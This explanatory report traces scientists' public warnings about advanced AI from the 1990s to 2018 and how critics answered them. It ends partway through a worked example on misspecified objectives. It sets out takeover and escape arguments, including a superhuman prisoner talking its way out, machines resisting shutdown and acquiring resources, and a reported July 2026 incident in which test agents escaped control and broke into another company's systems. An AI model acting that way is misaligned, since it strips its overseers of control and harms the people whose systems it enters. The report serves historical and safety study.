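# Scientists' public warnings about machine intelligence, from the 1990s to the 2010s, and how they were received

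## Who gave the warnings, and the terms they used

Between 1993 and 2019, some well-known scientists and engineers warned publicly that advanced machines might one day escape human control, replace people or kill them. They included Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines); the American computer designer Bill Joy; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Newspapers and broadcasters reported their statements widely. Other researchers, including some who built AI systems, replied that the danger was remote or that the idea rested on a confusion about what machines are.

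In this report, a warning is a public statement by a scientist that advanced machines could escape control, displace people or kill them. This definition excludes novels and films, and it excludes complaints about lost jobs or privacy unless the speaker tied them to a loss of control. "Scientist" is a slightly loose term here, since Joy was an engineer and Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book also counts as a warning, is a philosopher.

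### Single-task AI, general AI and superintelligence

The term AI covers machines with very different ranges of ability. Single-task AI does one job, such as playing chess or reading postcodes, and may do it better than any living person. General AI is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else is not one.

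Those who gave the warnings used different terms. Hawking spoke of "full artificial intelligence", and the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) said he feared machines that match or surpass people, which includes both general AI and superintelligence. Bostrom used "superintelligence" in the title of his book, and his university's Oxford Martin School (2014) described superintelligence as the point where machine brains surpass general human intelligence. This matters when reading the replies, because showing that superintelligence is a long way off does not show that general AI is too.

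### Forerunners

Worry about machine intelligence is older than the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and proposed destroying them all. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took up the theme in 1951, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quoted in the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* Turing thought that even if people could keep intelligent machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", humanity should feel greatly humbled.

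Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, stated the problem more exactly in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He cited a checkers (draughts) program that recorded its past games and adjusted the weight it gave each feature of a position according to which weights had been associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

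Wiener drew two dangers from this. The first was that a machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, so that being able to switch it off is of little use. The second was that its instructions might be wrong. Wiener wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. He was more worried about war. A machine that had learned strategy from war games with badly chosen rules might sacrifice national survival to win on points. Where people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A goal that leaves out or misstates something its designers care about is now called a misspecified objective. Neither example requires a machine that is hostile or smarter than a person.

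I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, added the idea of runaway improvement in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reprinted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), together with Good's forecast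 that somebody would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, though nobody did.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he raised the condition about control more than once. According to Muehlhauser, he wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he wrote that human control of the power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and near retirement, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

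What an intelligence explosion would take in practice became clearer in 2015, when the website Edge.org asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group concerned with the risks of superintelligence, collected extracts from the computer scientists' answers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a specialist in machine learning, divided the process into four steps:

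- The system runs experiments on the world.
- It discovers new simplifying structures, which let it get round calculations that would otherwise be too long to carry out.
- It designs and builds new computing mechanisms and new algorithms.
- It gives those new mechanisms enough autonomy and resources to go through the same steps themselves.

Dietterich thought the danger lay in handing over autonomy and resources, and he knew of no system that had done so. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, objected that Good had treated intelligence as a single superpower, when no amount of intelligence can solve some problems. Norvig quoted Good's famous passage but stopped before the words about docility, which make it a warning.

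### The main statements, 1993 to 2019

The later warnings fall into two groups with a quieter decade between them. Vinge spoke at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Warwick published a book, *March of the Machines*, in March 1997 and an accompanying article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), the next day. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when he wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) for the magazine *Wired*. Hawking followed in 2001 with an answer to the German magazine *Focus*, which newspapers garbled in translation. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) gives the dependable wording, which Angelica published after asking Hawking for the original.

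The second group begins with a new research centre at Cambridge, whose founders included the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), which traced the subject through British newspapers, credited the centre with bringing "existential risk" to the media's attention in 2012. In 2014, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of a Hollywood film as the occasion for a joint article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. Hawking later answered readers' questions on Reddit, and the World Economic Forum summarised the exchange in *Stephen Hawking* (2015). His last statement came in a posthumous book, which the Forum described in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

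| Date | Speaker | Profession | Place of publication | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | VISION-21 symposium | Superhuman intelligence will be possible within thirty years, and the human era will end soon after |
| 1997 | Warwick | Professor of cybernetics, Reading | *March of the Machines*; *Times Higher Education* | Machines will become more intelligent than people and rule them |
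| 2000 | Joy | Computer designer, Sun Microsystems | *Wired* | Intelligent robots may be possible by 2030 and could replace our species |
| 2001 | Stephen Hawking | Physicist, Cambridge | *Focus* | Computers may develop intelligence and take over |
| 2012 | Martin Rees, Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn | Astronomer; philosopher; co-founder of Skype | Launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | AI is one of the four greatest threats to the human species |
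| May 2014 | Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek | Three physicists and a computer scientist | *The Independent* | Creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learn to avoid the risks |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, Oxford | *Superintelligence* | Humanity's fate would come to depend on what a superintelligence did |
| December 2014 | Hawking | Physicist | BBC interview | Full AI could end the human race |
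| October 2015 | Hawking | Physicist | Reddit | The risk is great competence in pursuit of goals that differ from ours, and not malice |
| October 2018 | Hawking | Physicist | *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* | AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours |
| 2019 | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, Berkeley | *Human Compatible* | Machines that pursue fixed objectives can harm people, so researchers should design them differently |

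Hawking, who never worked on AI, appears in five of the eleven rows, and Russell, an AI researcher, appears in two. Elon Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, was often named in the same headlines, but the definition excludes him because he is an entrepreneur.

### What machines could do in 1997, 2014 and 2026

Two months after Warwick's book came out, Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. In 1960 Wiener had reported that friends in the field expected computers to reach master-level chess, a lower standard than beating the world champion, in 10 to 25 years. Most software of the 1990s was far less impressive than Deep Blue. Joy wrote that in some twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. People who predicted general AI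 at that time had no working example to cite, and Vinge and Joy relied chiefly on the steady growth in computing power.

By 2014 Hawking and his co-authors could list self-driving cars, the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and a computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* (IBM's Watson, in 2011). Programs trained on very large collections of examples could now label photographs in English, correctly identifying, for instance, a baby with a stuffed toy. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a firm critic of the warnings, conceded in his Edge essay that this was much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. He added that the program lacked the wider competence of a person who could write the same label, and that nobody knew how long the remaining research would take. Each of these systems could still do only a single task or a narrow range of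 tasks. Joscha Bach, another of the computer scientists in MIRI's collection, expected many more such systems before general AI arrived.

The AI systems of December 2026 come much closer to general AI than anything Warwick, Joy or Hawking saw. A single model can write software, discuss most academic subjects and work for long stretches as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself. Agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, though people still direct the work. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for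 sharing AI models.

### What the critics asked

Much of the criticism was about who was qualified to speak, since Hawking and Rees were eminent but had not worked in AI research. Critics also asked how soon the danger could come. Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot, told the BBC in 2014 that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", although he too expected full AI within a few decades.

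The other two questions are about the nature of machines. Joy traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Critics who reasoned like Searle asked whether a machine can want anything, and so whether it could have a motive to harm anyone. Whether harm requires a motive is a separate question, and Wiener thought his bottle factory could ruin its owner even though it had no desires.

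## Machines as rivals: the warnings of 1993 to 2001

Wiener's bottle factory did harm because it followed bad instructions. Most of the scientists who took up the subject in the 1990s had a different danger in mind. They described intelligent machines as a new species that would compete with humanity and win, as humans have done with other animals. Warwick gave the argument in its barest form, and Vinge, Joy and the roboticist Hans Moravec each relied on parts of it. It runs as follows:

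1. Computing power grows steadily.
2. With enough computing power, machines will pass human intelligence.
3. The more intelligent species dominates.
4. Machines will therefore displace humans.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about species, which is a generalisation from biology. The claims about computers are forecasts that anyone can now check against events.

### The growth of computing power

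In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He started from the retina, which scientists understood better than any other major circuit in the human nervous system, and compared it with the programs that let robots see. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match a retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. Ten trillion was ten thousand times the power of an average supercomputer in 1993. But calculating power had grown a thousandfold every 20 years for most of the century, and he expected hardware to match the brain in less than 50 years.

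*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* put the power of 1999's personal computers at a millionth of a human brain's, a gap of about 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. The gap would close in 20 years at the fastest of those rates and in 40 years at the slowest.

Until 1999, Joy did not expect the growth in computing power to last, because he thought chips would start to reach physical limits in about 2010. He changed his mind when a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace printed transistors, had become practical. He then expected the machines of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

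The other uncertain figure was the power of the brain. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than most scientists believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge said that in that case hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up".

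Computing power kept growing, although molecular electronics had little to do with it. Manufacturers went on printing smaller transistors on silicon and set many processors to work side by side. By about 2017, a graphics card made for video games could perform ten trillion operations a second, which was Moravec's figure for a human brain. Computers with such cards still did not have human-level intelligence. Moravec had forecast the hardware well, but his forecast was little help in predicting when anyone would know how to use it.

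### From fast computers to intelligent ones

Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also thought that computer networks and their users might together become a superhuman intelligence, or that people might reach it by improving the human brain biologically or by linking themselves closely to computers. Linking people to computers, he thought, would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the parts of a human mind that are hardest to build had already evolved.

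Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed to copy the order in which animals had evolved. In the early 1970s, programs could already reason about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He concluded that reasoning is easier than seeing and moving, skills that animals have been perfecting for hundreds of millions of years. Robots should therefore start with the abilities of simple animals and come to human reasoning last. His timetable had four generations of general-purpose robot:

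| Generation | Years | Millions of instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way about and handles everyday objects, following fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from its successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulates its surroundings and rehearses a task before trying it |
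| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasons about the simulation and understands language |

A fourth-generation robot could accept an instruction as general as "make a smarter robot", and Good's intelligence explosion could then begin.

The first prediction in Moravec's timetable failed. In 2010 no company sold a robot that could do general housework, and machines then acquired their abilities in nearly the opposite order to the one he had predicted. Today's AI models reason and converse without a body, and they skipped the reptile stage altogether. Moravec had misjudged dates before. He told the science fiction writer Charles Platt that in the 1970s he had expected an array of cheap microcomputers to match human intelligence by the mid-1980s. Platt reported in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, that Moravec had added 20 years to this forecast in about 1978.

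In *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 interview with Salon, Warwick said that computers already beat people at arithmetic, memory and logic, and that machines can detect ultraviolet light and X-rays. He asked in what ways the human brain would stay ahead. These advantages are weak evidence for general AI, since a pocket calculator has some of them.

Warwick's predicted dates also varied a good deal. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) said that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, which did not happen. Two years later he told Salon that computer brains would have roughly the power of human ones in 20 to 30 years. He told The Independent that a machine matching some human thinking abilities would exist within 50 years, a forecast that proved too cautious.

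Vinge was more exact, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The "thirty years" in his abstract ended in March 2023 without a superintelligent machine, so only the 2030 limit remains to be tested. After AI's mathematical results of 2026, that limit looks much less far-fetched than it did when he set it.

### Whether the more intelligent species dominates

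Warwick argued that intelligence must be what makes people dominant, since many animals are stronger or faster, and that more intelligent machines would therefore displace people. He told readers to expect machines to enslave people, farm them and perhaps keep them as pets.

Reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine* in the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, Andrew (1999) found a flaw in this argument: for most of the book, Warwick "equates intelligence with the power to dominate". The more intelligent species then dominates by definition, but it doesn't follow that a machine that excels at mathematics or planning will rule anyone. Warwick needed the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" to show that machines were gaining it, but his own meaning to show that they would take over.

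He also gave a counterexample to his own rule. If a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power appeared, he wrote, people could drop it in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. Its intelligence would not save it, because everyone else would still control the means of force. He answered the suggestion that people could likewise switch off a machine by pointing to their dependence on machines. An army that switched off its automated defences would be open to attack, he argued, and too many people relied on the internet for anyone to shut it down.

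Andrew also thought Warwick was wrong to picture a conflict between machines and people alone. Rebel machines would face people and loyal machines working together, which he thought made a takeover less likely.

The largest gap in the argument concerns motive. The claim that a more intelligent species "dominates" can mean that it is able to rule the others or that it will. Humans rule other animals because they can, and also because they want meat, land, labour and sport. These wants come from drives such as self-preservation and dominance, which evolved in animals through natural selection. A machine does not acquire these drives simply by becoming intelligent. The premise that the more intelligent species dominates therefore depends on the unstated assumption that intelligent machines will want to dominate, which the psychologist Steven Pinker later attacked.

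Vinge assumed something similar when he wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is imperfect because rabbits did not design humans. Elsewhere in the paper he was more careful, suggesting that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than a human with an enhanced brain, because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

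Warwick did try to explain where the motive would come from. According to Andrew, he expected the threat to come from machines that are given a goal of self-preservation or evolve one. His examples included computer networks that trade shares too fast for people to check the trades, and autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles. The missile is an odd example because it destroys itself when it succeeds, but it must survive until it reaches the target. A machine may therefore protect itself for the sake of its task without any goal of ruling people. In a similar case in Warwick's article, an automated defence system fires before the enemy does, which would kill people even though no machine had the goal of replacing them.

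In Moravec's version of the argument, machines could displace humans without wanting to dominate them. In a passage from his book *Robot* (1998), which Joy quoted, he described what happened when the Panama isthmus joined North and South America. Northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies and nervous systems outcompeted the southern marsupials and displaced almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robot industries in a completely free market to compete in the same way for matter, energy and space, until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life.

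He added that governments could prevent this by taxing the robots' output and using the revenue to support people. Displacement then depends on political decisions about whether to restrain the competition, and not only on how intelligent machines become.

### Who feared the successors and who welcomed them

Moravec expected robots to replace humanity and did not mind. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, he called future machines "mind children" and wrote that people should give them every advantage and then "bow out". Before that, he expected people to enjoy a comfortable retirement. Governments would tax companies run by robots and distribute the money as a pension, which would eventually begin at birth.

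He did not think the robots would resent this. Moravec wrote that an owner must suppress a human slave's inherited needs by force, but an engineer can build a robot to enjoy serving. He pointed to the worker castes of social insects and to mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young. With the law built into their software, robot corporations would have "no desire to cheat". In his view, then, a machine's desires depend on who builds it and how, and Warwick's slave-owning machines would result from bad engineering.

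When Platt asked whether robot companies would look for loopholes, as human ones do, Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable. In one failure he described, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running unsupervised in space. The machines there go on competing and improving until they want the Earth's materials too. He thought humanity would not last long after that, though the takeover would be "swift and painless".

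Platt also collected other scientists' reactions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific". Moravec answered that robots would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. The comparison is poor because parents die whether or not they have children, while the people in Moravec's account lose their place because of the robots.

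Warwick feared the same future. His publisher said that he wanted an international treaty to stop the spread of such machines. Warwick hoped that people could keep up with machines by joining themselves to them, an idea that Hawking also put forward in 2001. In August 1998 Warwick had a glass capsule of electronics surgically implanted in his arm for nine days, so that doors opened and lights came on as he walked through his department. Salon reported that he next planned to connect his nervous system to a computer. He told the magazine that people would be crazy to give machines power over how the world operates, and then described his own work on making robots more independent. Britain's society for AI researchers later protested against him.

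In the 1990s the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis used genetic algorithms, which improve a design by repeated variation and selection, to evolve artificial neural networks in computer hardware. He predicted a war between the supporters and the opponents of intelligent machines, and he believed that superintelligences might eliminate humanity. Because the war would be between people, it could begin before any superintelligence existed and would not require machines to have goals of their own.

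Vinge was uneasy about the future he predicted and saw no way to prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made it first. He also did not believe that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, so that one of their days would feel like more than 2,700 years. With that much time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that led to its release. Vinge thought built-in rules would not help either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted competitors.

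### Joy's essay of April 2000

Joy came to the subject through the work of Kurzweil and Moravec. After he and Kurzweil talked in the hotel bar, Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but felt obliged to answer his reasoning.

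Kaczynski had considered two cases. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because machines make better ones, until society becomes too complicated for people to run. By then switching the machines off would amount to suicide, so they do not have to seize power. In the other case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might then exterminate the majority, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals. Neither case relies on Warwick's premise about dominant species, because the danger comes from dependence on machines in the first and from human cruelty or indifference in the second.

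Joy's own argument covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of devices out of individual atoms and molecules) and robotics. He thought them more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He gave an example for each:

- Somebody could engineer a plague that spreads widely but kills selectively.
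- Tiny self-copying devices could escape from a laboratory and consume all living matter, an accident known as "gray goo".
- Once one intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step" to a species of robots that made evolved copies of themselves.

Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy believed that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Businesses were developing them to make money, and he thought publicising the dangers would not be profitable.

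Joy's own struggles with unreliable software had convinced him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He therefore expected the robotic future to go wrong more often than its enthusiasts supposed. His fear of mistakes is closer to Wiener's warning than to Warwick's.

AI has developed in a way that fits Joy's description only in part. Training a leading model takes data centres full of specialised chips, so AI has depended on large facilities, much as nuclear weapons did. But a finished model is easy to copy, and Joy had not worried much about software that copies itself, which he thought would at worst disable a machine or take down a network.

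Joy drew his main historical lesson from the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer's team at Los Alamos had set out to build one before Hitler could. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists wondered whether to stop, but Oppenheimer argued for going on. Joy attributed this largely to momentum, since the first test was near. The scientists went ahead even though one of them had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a risk that a revised calculation put at three in a million. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology to the United Nations, which never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that scientists must think about the consequences before they succeed, because an arms race is very hard to stop.

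He considered and rejected other remedies. Leaving the Earth would abandon most of humanity, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. A defensive shield of tiny machines could attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, and scientists would swear an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

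The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The conventions ban biological and chemical weapons but not research in biology and chemistry, whereas Joy proposed to restrict research. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention and then kept making biological weapons in secret.

### The replies to Joy

In the essay, Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent", and that others told him his worries were nothing new. The essay itself drew a much livelier public response. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, observed that the warnings were not entirely new and had attracted attention because Joy was a leading technologist. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the website Extropy.org within weeks of Joy's essay, made a similar complaint, accusing him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject.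 Bringsjord (2006) still described Joy's argument as highly influential.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published a more substantial reply in the same month as Joy's essay. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) said that Joy had tunnel vision, because he saw the technology coming but overlooked the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would shape it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but public opposition, regulation and treaties had drastically slowed the whole industry. Genetic engineering had also seemed unstoppable until boycotts and protests forced companies to retreat.

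Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others easy. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they compared Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus had calculated that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000 and far outrun its food supply, but it grew sixfold and food production kept pace. They added that self-copying things depend on their surroundings, so people can control such things by controlling the places where they live. This is a good answer to gray goo, but it works less well against a machine intelligent enough to change its surroundings. For that case, they relied on a technical judgement.

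They wrote that computer science was "almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with a five-year-old's language, common sense and ability to learn. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had been asked to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and had collectively answered zero. This part of the reply has aged badly. Today's AI models use language far better than any five-year-old, and the experts' answer ruled out displacement not just in the near future but at any time.

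Brown and Duguid's social argument has held up better, partly because it is more modest. They thanked Joy for raising the alarm and expected him to be wrong because society would hear him and act, so their argument still depends on people acting.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about what was technically possible, and often defended him on that point against sceptics, but he objected to giving up whole fields of research. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of many separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no single programme to cancel. Stopping biotechnology would deprive cancer patients of treatments. A broad ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only ones with the expertise.

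He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which engineers would give up only specific designs. For example, they would agree never to build a device that could copy itself in the natural environment. Any other self-copying device would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up with threats, and estimated the damage from viruses at less than a thousandth of the benefit people get from computers.

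These safeguards suit small devices that can't think for themselves. Kurzweil acknowledged that nobody could count on robots more intelligent than people to remain friendly, but his proposals barely address that problem. A central computer can withhold instructions from a simple device, but an intelligent robot might work them out for itself, much as Vinge's prisoner talks its way out.

In 2008 Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, attacked the part of Joy's case that Kurzweil had accepted. He argued that Joy's reasoning about AI and robots fails, and that people should fear what some humans may do with robots, not the robots themselves. He pointed out that Joy and Moravec assume a person is ultimately software that can run in different bodies. Bringsjord rejected this view and added a new argument against it, though he said his case against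 Joy did not depend on that argument. If the mind were a computation, he argued, the world's best scientists should have been able to build a mind after enough years of trying. They had been trying since 1950 and still could not make a machine that conversed as well as a sharp toddler.

Machines can now do that and much more, so the new argument has lost its main evidence. Bringsjord may still be right that a person is more than software, which would matter to anyone who, like Kurzweil, hopes to live on in a machine. It matters less to the people Joy thought machines might displace, because a machine can take over their work or run their country's defences whether or not it has a mind like theirs.

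## Machines that pursue the wrong objective: the warnings of 2014 to 2018

The scientists who warned about AI between 2014 and 2018 worried mainly, as Wiener had with his bottle factory, that a capable machine could do great damage by carrying out instructions that leave out something people care about. They seldom described machines as a rival species. Warwick's argument had depended on machines wanting to dominate, but the newer argument requires only a misspecified objective and a machine that is good at achieving it.

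The common source of these warnings was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. Scientists who spoke in public took only a few ideas from it. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely intelligent machine could pursue a goal that people would find pointless or terrible. He thought it very hard to write down a goal that people would be content to see a superintelligence achieve. A mistake might also be permanent, because the machine could stop anyone from correcting it.

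MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) traced Hawking's and Musk's widely repeated comments of that year to the book. But Hawking's first statement of 2014 appeared a few months before the book and contains nothing about wrong objectives.

### The joint article of 2014

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published their article in the *Huffington Post* in April 2014, and *The Independent* ran a version on 1 May. The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, was in cinemas at the time. The four scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

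The scientists began with the speed of progress in AI. Companies were investing heavily in it, and the scientists expected the advances of the coming decades to make its recent successes look small. This happened within about one decade.

They then argued that the benefits could be huge. They wrote that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI to magnify it. They put the end of war, disease and poverty high on the list of possible benefits. It is doubtful that greater intelligence would bring peace, since wars do not usually start because people lack the intelligence to avoid them. An open letter of January 2015 reused much of this passage but dropped the word "war".

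They next claimed that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain does. This claim is safe but modest, since it shows that superintelligence is possible, not that anyone will build it or when.

The scientists also thought an "explosive transition" was possible, citing Good and Vinge for the idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, invent more than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

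Finally, they complained that hardly anybody was preparing. They compared this to receiving a message from aliens who would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we would leave the lights on. They wrote that little serious research was going on outside four non-profit institutes. The April version, which the Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website, described the institutes as small. The four were the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's institute at Oxford), MIRI, the Cambridge centre that Rees had co-founded, and the Future of Life Institute in Boston. Tegmark was president of the Boston institute, and Hawking advised both it and the Cambridge centre. They were therefore partly recommending their own organisations, but their description of the field was accurate.

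The alien comparison illustrates well how long preparation might take, but it doesn't fit the problem itself, because aliens would arrive with goals that people had no part in choosing, whereas engineers choose the objectives of the machines they build. The four scientists explained why people might lose control of a superintelligence, but not why it would then do harm. A reader could easily supply an explanation from Warwick's dominant species or a film robot, but Russell gave a different one six months later.

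### Russell's argument about optimisation

In November 2014 the Edge website published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) argued that AI was a useful set of techniques wrapped in a mythology that resembled religion. He asked his audience to imagine cheap killer drones that anyone could make on a 3-D printer. The drones would be equally deadly whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them out. Lanier concluded that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He thought that worrying about the algorithm avoided the political problem of controlling the drones.

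Russell (2014) replied on the same site with a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine*. He conceded that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially those that relied on growing computing power or on consciousness and evil intent appearing by themselves. His own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

Designers give a machine a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every possible outcome. Russell called the machine's decisions high-quality if it reliably finds the actions with the highest expected score. A machine can therefore make excellent decisions in this sense while producing results that nobody wants.

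Russell then described how this happens. Suppose a machine can affect *n* variables but its score depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often set the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

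He also thought that a capable machine would try to stay in operation and acquire resources to finish its task. A machine on the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. This is a fair answer to Lanier, because his remedy works for a drone but is much harder to apply when the actuators include everything connected to a network.

### A worked example

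Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between cooling a power station (*c*) and supplying a town (*t*), so that *c* + *t* = 100. Its designers tell it to maximise 10√*c*. Because of the square root, each extra unit of water cools the station a little less than the one before, but always helps. The machine therefore chooses *c* = 100 and *t* = 0. The town gets no water because the objective leaves out its supply, not because the machine is hostile to it.

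Suppose people value the town's water by the same formula. The joint value is then 10√*c* + 10√*t*. It is highest when one more unit would be worth the same in either place. This happens when 5/√*c* = 5/√*t*, so *c* = *t* = 50.

| Cooling (*c*) | Town (*t*) | Machine's score | Value to the town | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 75 | 25 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 136.6 |
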